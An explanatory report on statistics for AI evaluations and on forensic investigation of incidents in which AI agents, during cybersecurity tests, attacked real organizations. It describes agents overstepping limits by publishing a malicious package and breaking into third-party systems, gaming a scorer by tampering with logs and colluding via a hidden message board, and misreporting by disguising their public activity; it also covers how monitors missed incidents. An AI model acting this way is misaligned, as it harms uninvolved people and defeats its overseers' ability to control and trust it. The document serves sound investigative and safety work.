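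A safer rule is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, rather than when the result looks good. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces AISI's optstop, which updates a Bayesian interval during the test and stops when the interval becomes narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Pilditch tried optstop with a width of 5 percentage points in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials. It would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the trials, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 points.

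The method assumes that items within a group are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the tester presents them in random order. If the easy scenarios come first, optstop may stop before it reaches the hard ones. Its intervals can also contain the true value less often than they should. In a simulation, they did so only about 80 percent of the time instead of the intended 94 percent.

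Rare harms are the hardest case because the interval narrows quickly when run after run shows no harm. When the measured rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate among them was about 5 percent, but Pilditch tested it separately.

The safeguard is much too weak to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000. With a simple Bayesian interval and a uniform prior, reaching a width of 5 percentage points takes about 70 clean runs, and the fivefold penalty raises that to about 350. The tester would then know that the rate is probably below 1 percent. optstop's own model would give somewhat different numbers, but a tester who cares about rare events still has to set a much narrower target width.

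### Rates too low to count

Even very rare behaviours matter when a model is used at large scale, and repeated sampling can show how often they occur. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When each request was sampled 10,000 times at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

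A language model graded those answers, and small grading errors add up at this scale. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests whose answers were all harmless. Grading errors may therefore account for part of the 74 percent, and testers who report very rare events should have people read the flagged answers.

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw samples from this altered version, and correct for the change:

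estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write answer x_i, and q is the probability that the altered version would. If the altered version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer adds 1/5,000 of an event to the sum. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

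The method needs access to the model's weights, and it works badly if the altered version rarely makes the same kind of mistake as the original. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not reason at length, so its accuracy for long agent runs is unknown. They also used it to show that the estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the estimate for another. They generated 25 harmless rewordings of each request. Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28 percent for the worst rewording.

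Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such bad prompts before anyone has seen them. For each test prompt they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the behaviour. They convert this probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the share S of prompts with scores above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

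ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst has an elicitation probability of 1 percent and the tenth worst has 0.1 percent. Their natural logarithms are −4.6 and −6.9, so moving from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000 multiplied the logarithm by two-thirds. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by two-thirds again. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 5 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 13 percent.

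Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, this fell to 72 percent, and they underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little computation but leaves out every other harmful answer.

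The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, and with only ten points the fit depends heavily on which prompts were in the sample. The first assumption is more worrying for safety. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failures would be too rare to find in random tests before then but might be common afterwards, and a curve fitted to its earlier behaviour would not predict the change.

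*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. It draws a set of prompts, keeps the ones that produce the most severe behaviour, and searches near them for prompts that are at least as bad. After repeating this, it multiplies the probabilities from each stage to get the much smaller probability of the rare behaviour. For example, if three stages each keep the worst tenth and 30 percent of prompts in a final stage reach the danger level, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

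This method needs no access to the weights and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. But it needs a graded measure of severity, such as the length of an answer, whereas deleting a folder is a yes-or-no event. The prompts are also artificial, because the method builds them from random points in another model's representation of words. So Eshra and colleagues offer their probabilities for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour will occur in use.

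### Repeating the training

Each of these rates describes one finished set of weights. Larsen's seeds, for instance, were sampling seeds, so the results don't show how a second Llama trained the same way would respond to the same requests.

Models trained with different seeds can behave very differently even when they score about the same on a standard test. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy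 ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Every copy did well on the standard test because it resembled the training data, but the training did not determine how a copy would treat the swapped sentences.

Safety behaviour in unfamiliar situations may vary in a similar way, although BERT is a small model and judging sentences is very different from making decisions as an agent. There is less evidence for modern models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan et al., 2024) measured differences between language models pretrained from different seeds, but only on tests of ability, not misbehaviour.

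An estimate from a few training runs has a wide margin of error. In the earlier example of a new training method, the five models' deletion rates averaged 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The 95 percent interval for the method's average rate extends 2.78 × 3.5/√5 points either way, from about 0.6 to 9.4 percent. The developer can't tell whether the method improves on the old model's 6 percent, even if it has measured each model's rate almost perfectly.

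Few laboratories could afford to train a leading model even five times. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Repeated runs would also occupy chips that a developer could use to train its next model. Outsiders usually lack the training data and code as well as the money.

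The later stages of training use far less computing, so developers can more easily repeat them, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies show that this can reveal a lot of variation. But it leaves out any variation from pretraining, so the results only support claims about later training that starts from that pretrained model. Developers can also repeat the whole process with many small models, but they then need separate evidence that large models vary in the same way.

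## Incident forensics: establishing what happened

After an incident, investigators want to know what happened in one particular run. New runs can't show them that, so they need complete, unaltered records of the original. Exact re-execution matters most when they suspect the software that ran the model, because they can give that software the same input and see whether it fails again.

### Searching 141,000 transcripts, then 481 million

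In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Four of the six involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

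The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody had noticed it. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. Without the stored transcripts, the incidents might never have been discovered.

Even so, the search was incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The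 search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That last result is a claim of absence, so its reliability depends on how well the scan detects incidents. Finding four out of four is weak evidence that it detects them well. A scan with only a 47 percent chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5 percent of the time. The scan's designers also knew what those four looked like. They could test it better by adding transcripts of many kinds of simulated incidents and counting how many it finds.

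A model used to read transcripts can wrongly accept claims made in them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the most serious of the incidents. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this.

The first search went wrong at an earlier stage, because the list of transcripts to read was incomplete. A developer can avoid this by having the machines that start the runs keep an inventory of every run and the networks it could reach.

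### Why rerunning the tests could not replace the record

If the company had kept the weights, prompts and sampling seeds but deleted the transcripts, it could not have recovered the events by running the tests again, because much of what the models read came from outside systems that have since changed. In the most serious incident, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. According to Anthropic, the package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

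A rerun would receive different replies from these systems and could unfold differently. It would also be a new attack on real organizations. A simulated internet would avoid that harm, but its builders would need the original transcripts to make it return the same replies.

Runs can also affect one another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. One agent left accounts and files on an outside platform, along with instructions, and later agents found and used them. To repeat one of those later runs, a tester would first have to recreate what the earlier agent had left. AISI and the platform have since removed those traces to protect the public.

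The same incident shows why investigators can't rely on what remains visible outside the test environment. When someone publicly challenged a code change that an agent had proposed, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI learned of the incident when its network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and it then reviewed the full set of runs.

### Incomplete and altered records

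Outside investigators usually depend on the developer to tell them which records exist. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the Hugging Face intrusion. They planned to stay for two days but spent six there. According to METR (2026), they went back once to ask how OpenAI constructed the datasets and to run more experiments. They returned again after noting that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They believe the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

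No one could have explained that intrusion from a single transcript. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, but the published investigation goes back to 26 June.

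Greenblatt adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to fool the program that scored them. Logs on a machine that an agent controls are therefore poor evidence of what the agent did. A safer system sends each entry at once to a machine the agent can't reach and links the entries with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the data:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

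Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the code for everything before it, and H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so anyone who kept a copy of a later code can detect the change. Investigators can't use the chain to find actions that the system never logged, so they also need to compare the transcript with a separate source, such as AISI's network monitoring.

### Three faults in the serving software

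Sometimes the record is accurate but the software that produced the model's output was faulty. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the model.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when some requests for the Sonnet 4 model were sent to servers configured for much longer inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for the next one. About 30 percent of people who used the programming tool Claude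 Code during this period had at least one misrouted message.

A second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors. The company reverted the setting on 2 September.

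The hardest fault to find was in top-k selection, the step that picks the most probable tokens before the software draws one. To save time, the TPU servers used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. A hidden compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, losing the first would raise the other two to about 73 and 27 percent.

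A workaround added in December 2024 had hidden this fault in the approximate method. Engineers added it after noticing that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. They later traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in number formats. Some steps used 16 bits and others 32, so different parts of the program identified different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

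### Why the usual tests missed them

Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before it changes its systems, but these did not show the decline that users had noticed. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not lead to a wrong final answer. The evaluations were also noisy. If a model normally scores 90 percent on a test and a fault makes 0.8 percent of requests fail completely, the score falls to about 89.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, a tester would need about 28,000 questions before the change and as many after it. The real faults were harder to detect than this because many affected answers were only slightly worse.

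A larger test would not have helped if its requests never reached the misconfigured servers. The company has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

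### Reproducing the fault

Resending a user's prompt was an unreliable way to find the top-k fault, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and also depended on which operations ran before and after the top-k operation and whether debugging tools were on. Someone who reran a failed request by itself, with a debugger attached, could easily have changed the conditions that caused the failure.

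The engineers reduced the problem to a short program that ran only the suspect operation, which finds the largest numbers in a list. Anthropic notes that this program gave correct results on ordinary processors. The engineers shared it with the developers of the approximate method that the operation used. The correct answer is the same on any chip, so one clearly wrong result was enough to prove that the software was faulty, without any statistics.

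The short program could not show which users' answers the fault had spoiled. To find out, investigators would need to know which server handled each request and with what batch size. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 after noticing complaints that fitted the fault. Engineers could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but Anthropic reversed the change for that model too, as a precaution. This was sensible, because failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the fault is absent when nobody knows all the conditions that trigger it.

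Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem in the software around the model in spring 2026. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning from a conversation once, after the user had been away for more than an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

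In such a case, the model and the software that serves it may be working correctly, and rerunning the model on the full conversation would reveal nothing wrong. Investigators have to look at the input that actually reached the model. For example, if the file-server agent deletes the backups, investigators should check whether the scaffold dropped the instruction not to delete them.

### What to store for a later replay

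Programmers use record-and-replay debuggers to repeat failures that depend on outside events. The debugger records whatever enters a program from outside or by chance, such as file contents, network messages, clock readings and the order in which parallel parts of the program ran. During replay, it supplies the recorded values and the program recomputes everything else.

For an agent, the outside inputs are the prompts and tool outputs, and the sampling seed determines the random draws. It is much safer to store the model's own tokens too. The weights can in principle regenerate them, but the model's arithmetic can change with the batch. With everything stored, investigators can test the scaffold and the model separately. They can replay the scaffold with the stored model outputs to look for a scaffold fault, or give the model the stored inputs to check its answers.

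*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers should keep for investigators: activity logs, information about the system and information about its tools. The table below is based on that list, with batch sizes and separate network logs added because of the incidents described above.

| What to store | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received and wrote, including hidden instructions and reasoning | Rebuild the model's exact input at each step |
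| Inputs and outputs of all other components, such as filters and other models | Distinguish a model's mistake from a scaffold fault |
| Tool calls, replies and errors, with times | Return the same replies after an outside system has changed |
| The state of each tool before, during and after the run | Restart from a saved state if the replay departs from the recording |
| The agent's accounts and permissions, and how it got them | Separate the agent's actions from those of a user or intruder |
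| Versions of the model, scaffold and tools, with a log of changes | Restore the old system and check whether a recent change caused the fault |
| Sampling seed, temperature, server and batch sizes | Recompute the model's tokens |
| Identifiers for sessions and agents | Find other runs that used the same files or accounts |
| Network logs on a machine the agent can't reach | Check the transcript against a separate record |

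Investigators also need access to the model itself. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved in an incident, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff.

Complete logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted versions in incident reports and keeping the full logs for investigators who need them. They recommend a standard storage period, with longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A 30-day limit on test transcripts would have destroyed the record of the January intrusion about six months before anyone looked for it. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

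### Checking that the stated model wrote a stored text

Even an unaltered log may attribute text to a model that didn't produce it. The provider might have used compressed weights, or someone might have written part of the transcript by hand before it was logged. If the original set-up still exists and produces the same output every time, investigators can rerun the model and compare its tokens with the log. On different hardware, rounding differences can make the rerun diverge even from a genuine record.

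*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this divergence by giving the prompt and the stored answer to a trusted copy of the model, which calculates its token scores at every position in one pass instead of generating new text. The scores at each position are based on the stored text before it, so a rounding difference at one token doesn't change the text used at later positions.

The check then repeats the random draw. Many inference engines draw a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the largest total, which gives the same probabilities as the usual formula. The sampling seed determines the noise, so a verifier who has the seed can calculate

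d = max_i (z_i + T g_i) − (z_s + T g_s)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, g_i is the noise and s is the stored token. If the trusted copy would have chosen the same token, d is zero. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1, 2.2 and 0.5, so the trusted copy chooses the second token. If the stored token is the first, d is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the stored token is the third, d is 1.7, which is far too large for rounding to explain.

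The verifier caps very large values, averages d over many tokens, and compares this average with those from set-ups known to be correct. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens matched when the provider had followed the specification. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished weights compressed to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because most tokens stay the same even when the set-up is slightly wrong.

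Mixed hardware makes small faults harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU as correct, they could no longer use the average value of d to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model. Nor could they use it to detect a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most probable tokens 1 percent of the time. Both faults became detectable when they gave more weight to rare, large values of d. They also had to decide which software counted as correct, and left one widely used package out of the main comparison because it differed from the reference about as much as a compressed working memory did.

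Without the seed, a verifier can check whether the trusted copy assigns the stored text about the probability expected. Detecting faults such as compression this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature. The tests described earlier for comparing two services also work without a seed, but they apply to a large collection of answers and can't authenticate a particular transcript. Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation would be stronger, but one such system would need weeks of computing for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model.

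Another approach is to store a fingerprint of the model's internal values during the original run. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the largest values. Karvonen and colleagues reduce all the values to a short list of numbers, and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, so a forger could write a transcript by hand, run it through the right model and obtain a matching fingerprint.

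The seed protects better against forgery. If the forger cannot control the seed, a forged token matches the random draw only with the probability that the model gave it. A forged command of ten tokens, each with a probability of 50 percent, would match at every token about once in 1,000 attempts. An average over a long transcript could hide ten bad tokens, so investigators should also examine the largest values of d individually.

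A company that can choose the seed after an accident can still submit a false transcript without writing any of it. The file-server agent spares the backups in 94 percent of runs, so the company could rerun the task with a new seed, probably get a clean transcript on the first try, and file it as the original. Every token would pass the check. To prevent this, the company has to deposit the seed with someone else before the run starts. The check also doesn't verify tool outputs. If someone changes a recorded tool output and lets the model continue from there with the original seed, the new text will pass too, and investigators can find the change only by comparing the transcript with the server's logs.

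## Incident forensics: establishing why it happened and whether it would recur

A transcript that passes these checks may already contain an explanation of the incident, because reasoning models write out their thinking before they act. In July 2026, Anthropic based its first account of the Claude break-ins on this written reasoning. It called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real organizations because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

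The stated beliefs did not follow the evidence. Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed each tool output from that run to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the systems as real for only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in as many as 88 percent of its answers soon after it had committed itself to publishing a malicious package, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

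The answers also depended on how the company asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. These comparisons make the stated beliefs hard to trust, but they don't show what would have stopped the attack. Investigators need to change something in the transcript and see whether the model acts differently to find that out.

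### How branch resampling works

Branch resampling means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, edited or not, and sampling many continuations. An investigator can use it to test the earlier suspicion that the file-server agent deleted a company's backups because of a wrong label.

1. Choose the point. It should come after the agent has read the label and before it has decided what to do. From a much earlier point, many continuations would never reach the folder. From a later one, the agent may already have settled on deleting it.
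2. Restart the agent there without any edit, and draw 100 continuations with new sampling seeds. This baseline is necessary because the original run was a single draw and may have been an unusual one.
3. Correct the label and leave everything else alone, except for any earlier passage that would now contradict it.
4. Draw another 100 continuations. The recorded tool outputs run out as soon as the agent issues a new command, so the investigator has to stop after one action, restore a copy of the server, or have another model invent the replies.
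5. Grade all 200 continuations by a rule fixed beforehand.
6. Compare the two rates.

The investigator needs the weights and the stored tokens, but doesn't need to reproduce the arithmetic bit for bit. Restarting the run without edits statistically replicates the rest of it, and restarting it with a single edit tests how robust the rest is to that change.

The comparison also says something about the original event. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent deletes the folder in 80 of 100 continuations with the wrong label and in 5 of 100 with the right one. Imagine that each continuation could happen twice with the same luck, once under each label. Only 5 in 100 delete the folder under the right label, so at most 5 of the 80 deletions would have happened anyway. If p₁ is the rate with the suspected cause and p₀ the rate without it, the probability that a given deletion needed the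 wrong label is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

or 94 percent here. This assumes that the investigator has measured both rates accurately and that the edit changed nothing except the label.

### A model that stopped once

One of the Claude incidents involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment shut down the model's assigned target after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. After long deliberation, it concluded that the real internet was a sealed replica, then attacked neighbouring systems that belonged to third parties. At its 1,238th action, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

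On its own, the transcript suggests that the model stops once it learns that a target is real. Anthropic restarted the model from that moment with several different edits and let it take up to ten more actions.

| Edit at the stopping point | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name or other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
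| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |

The last three edits are prefills, in which the investigator writes the opening of the model's reasoning and the model continues it. The neutral prefill is a control, since inserting any text might change what the model does. The effect of the "real" prefill is therefore the difference between 14 and 100 percent. That difference is still very large, but it shows what the model does after reaching the right conclusion, and in the unedited continuations the model seldom acted as if it had reached that conclusion.

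The zeros are weaker evidence than the 100 because the baseline was already close to zero. A model that still stopped 5.5 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of producing no stops in 50 continuations. Investigators need at least 53 continuations to get that chance below 5 percent.

The July explanation was partly right for this model. Whether the model treated the target as real did affect whether it attacked, but its reading of the evidence was skewed. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the model had investigated the internet, the model concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a fluke. When Anthropic replaced the evidence with unmistakable signs that the targets were real, the model never attacked them, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

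In another edit, Anthropic changed the task instead of the evidence, telling the model that it could end a broken task with a certain command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns every time when it was restarted from the point where it had discovered that its target was gone. It gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time when it was restarted from its later deliberation about the internet. The lack of a way out was therefore also a cause of the attack, and test designers can easily provide one.

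### Whether the attack would have ended anyway

A 5.5 percent chance of stopping sounds alarming, but it covers only ten actions, and this run lasted more than 1,300. If each further window of ten actions gave the model the same chance, independently of the others, the probability of stopping within k windows would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)ᵏ

This is 43 percent for ten windows and 94 percent for 50. Half of such attacks would end within about 13 windows.

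The decisions may not be independent. Suppose one continuation in ten has a 55 percent chance of stopping in each window, while the other nine never stop. The average for the first window is still 5.5 percent, but no more than 10 percent of the attacks will ever end this way. In the extreme case, a continuation that gets through the first window never stops.

| Assumption | Stops within 10 actions | Within 100 | Within 500 |
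|---|---|---|---|
| Every window is independent | 5.5% | 43% | 94% |
| One continuation in ten is wary | 5.5% | 10% | 10% |
| The first window decides everything | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

More generally, if q is a continuation's chance of stopping in each window, the probability of stopping within k windows is 1 − E[(1 − q)ᵏ], where E is the average over continuations. If q varies between continuations, this probability is lower than if they all had the average q. Assuming independence and a constant rate therefore gives an optimistic estimate, unless later evidence makes the model more likely to stop.

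Anthropic is unsure which assumption is closer to the truth, but the original run provides some evidence. The model began breaking into neighbouring systems at about action 772, about 46 windows before it stopped. If its chance of stopping had been 5.5 percent per window, it would have had only a 7 percent chance of continuing that long. The rate was probably lower before the company's name appeared, which fits the finding that the model never stopped when the name looked fake. If so, 5.5 percent is the rate just after a strong clue, and a model that never saw such a clue might have continued until its time or tokens ran out.

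Anthropic restarted the model at this point because it had stopped there, which also creates a selection effect. If a run contains many points where the model has a small chance of stopping, a stop at any particular one will look lucky, even when the model was likely to stop somewhere.

To help settle the matter, investigators could let each continuation run for several hundred actions and calculate, for each window, what share of the attacks still under way ended in it. A steady share would support independence, while a falling share would suggest that the remaining continuations were less likely to stop. But even if the share held steady, the model could do a lot of damage before stopping. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company's website and had downloaded all its users' email addresses about 45 actions later.

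### Cues that changed the words and cues that changed the actions

The experiments on Mythos 5 provided the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had kept the attack going, evidence against the simulation should have weakened both the belief and the attack. Anthropic restarted the model at two points, when it was still exploring the network (action 58) and when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package (action 67). It edited the tool outputs to make the surroundings look more or less real, for example by changing certificate details, and sampled five turns each time.

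At action 67, the signs of reality raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent. At action 58, that second share was higher, between 74 and 89 percent, and again neither kind of evidence changed it significantly.

A defender of the July explanation could reply that a model can write "might be real" while still considering a simulation much more likely. Another edit supports this reply. When a line in the tool output stated flatly that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 gave up its original route to publishing the package in every continuation, although in 22 percent it then searched for a simulated way to do so. So the model changed course when told outright that the target was real, but not when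 it only had doubts. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which seems fair, since a careful agent would also stop at a substantial chance of attacking strangers.

The timing of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came immediately before the model's next move, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. With one, two or three model turns in between, it stopped 55, 45 and 40 percent of the time, and without the message it never stopped. With only 20 continuations per condition, chance could easily explain the differences among 55, 45 and 40 percent, but not the drop from 90 to 40 percent. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent actions give it a kind of momentum, and it found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

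Opus 4.7 had a different problem. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one. The model attacked the real company while writing that the site and its users were real, and it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none. In restarts of the key moments, it raised the question of authorization unprompted in its reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time.

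Anthropic tested cues about reality and cues about permission separately. In unedited continuations, the model acted against the real site about 69 percent of the time. A registration record showing the business was years old left the rate at about 67 percent. A banner on the site saying access was not permitted lowered it to 23 percent, and most of the remaining cases involved reading pages or data. A forceful note in the user's turn saying access was prohibited lowered it to zero.

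The published percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per condition. At that size, the 95 percent interval for the effect of the registration record runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 17, so the experiment can't exclude a moderate effect. The banner's effect is much clearer, with an interval running from a fall of about 28 points to a fall of about 64. The banner also identified the site as a production system, meaning one in real use, so the two cues are not a perfect contrast. But the model was already treating the site as real, so the banner's statement about permission is the likelier reason for the drop.

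### Editing a summary of the run

AISI used a different design for its own July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute could not yet say in August when the model had understood that its actions were real. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) how the model reacted when they told it more and more plainly that its actions were real.

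Järviniemi and colleagues used compaction, a routine step in long runs. When a transcript approaches the model's length limit, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. They produced such a summary just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then wrote 16 edits to it indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Some edits removed misleading details, and others stated outright that the maintainer was out of scope and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. Each continuation lasted up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the replies to Mythos 5's commands.

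Mythos 5 attacked as often with the edits as without them. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in all 25 continuations, so the true rate is at least 89 percent with 95 percent confidence. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section explicitly forbidding attacks on the maintainer and instructing the model to undo what it had already done. It still continued the attack in 3 of 25 continuations (12 percent, with an interval of 4 to 30 percent).

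In separate branches, Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model questions instead of letting it work. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. That result depends partly on the question, since asking only whether the maintainer was real showed a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

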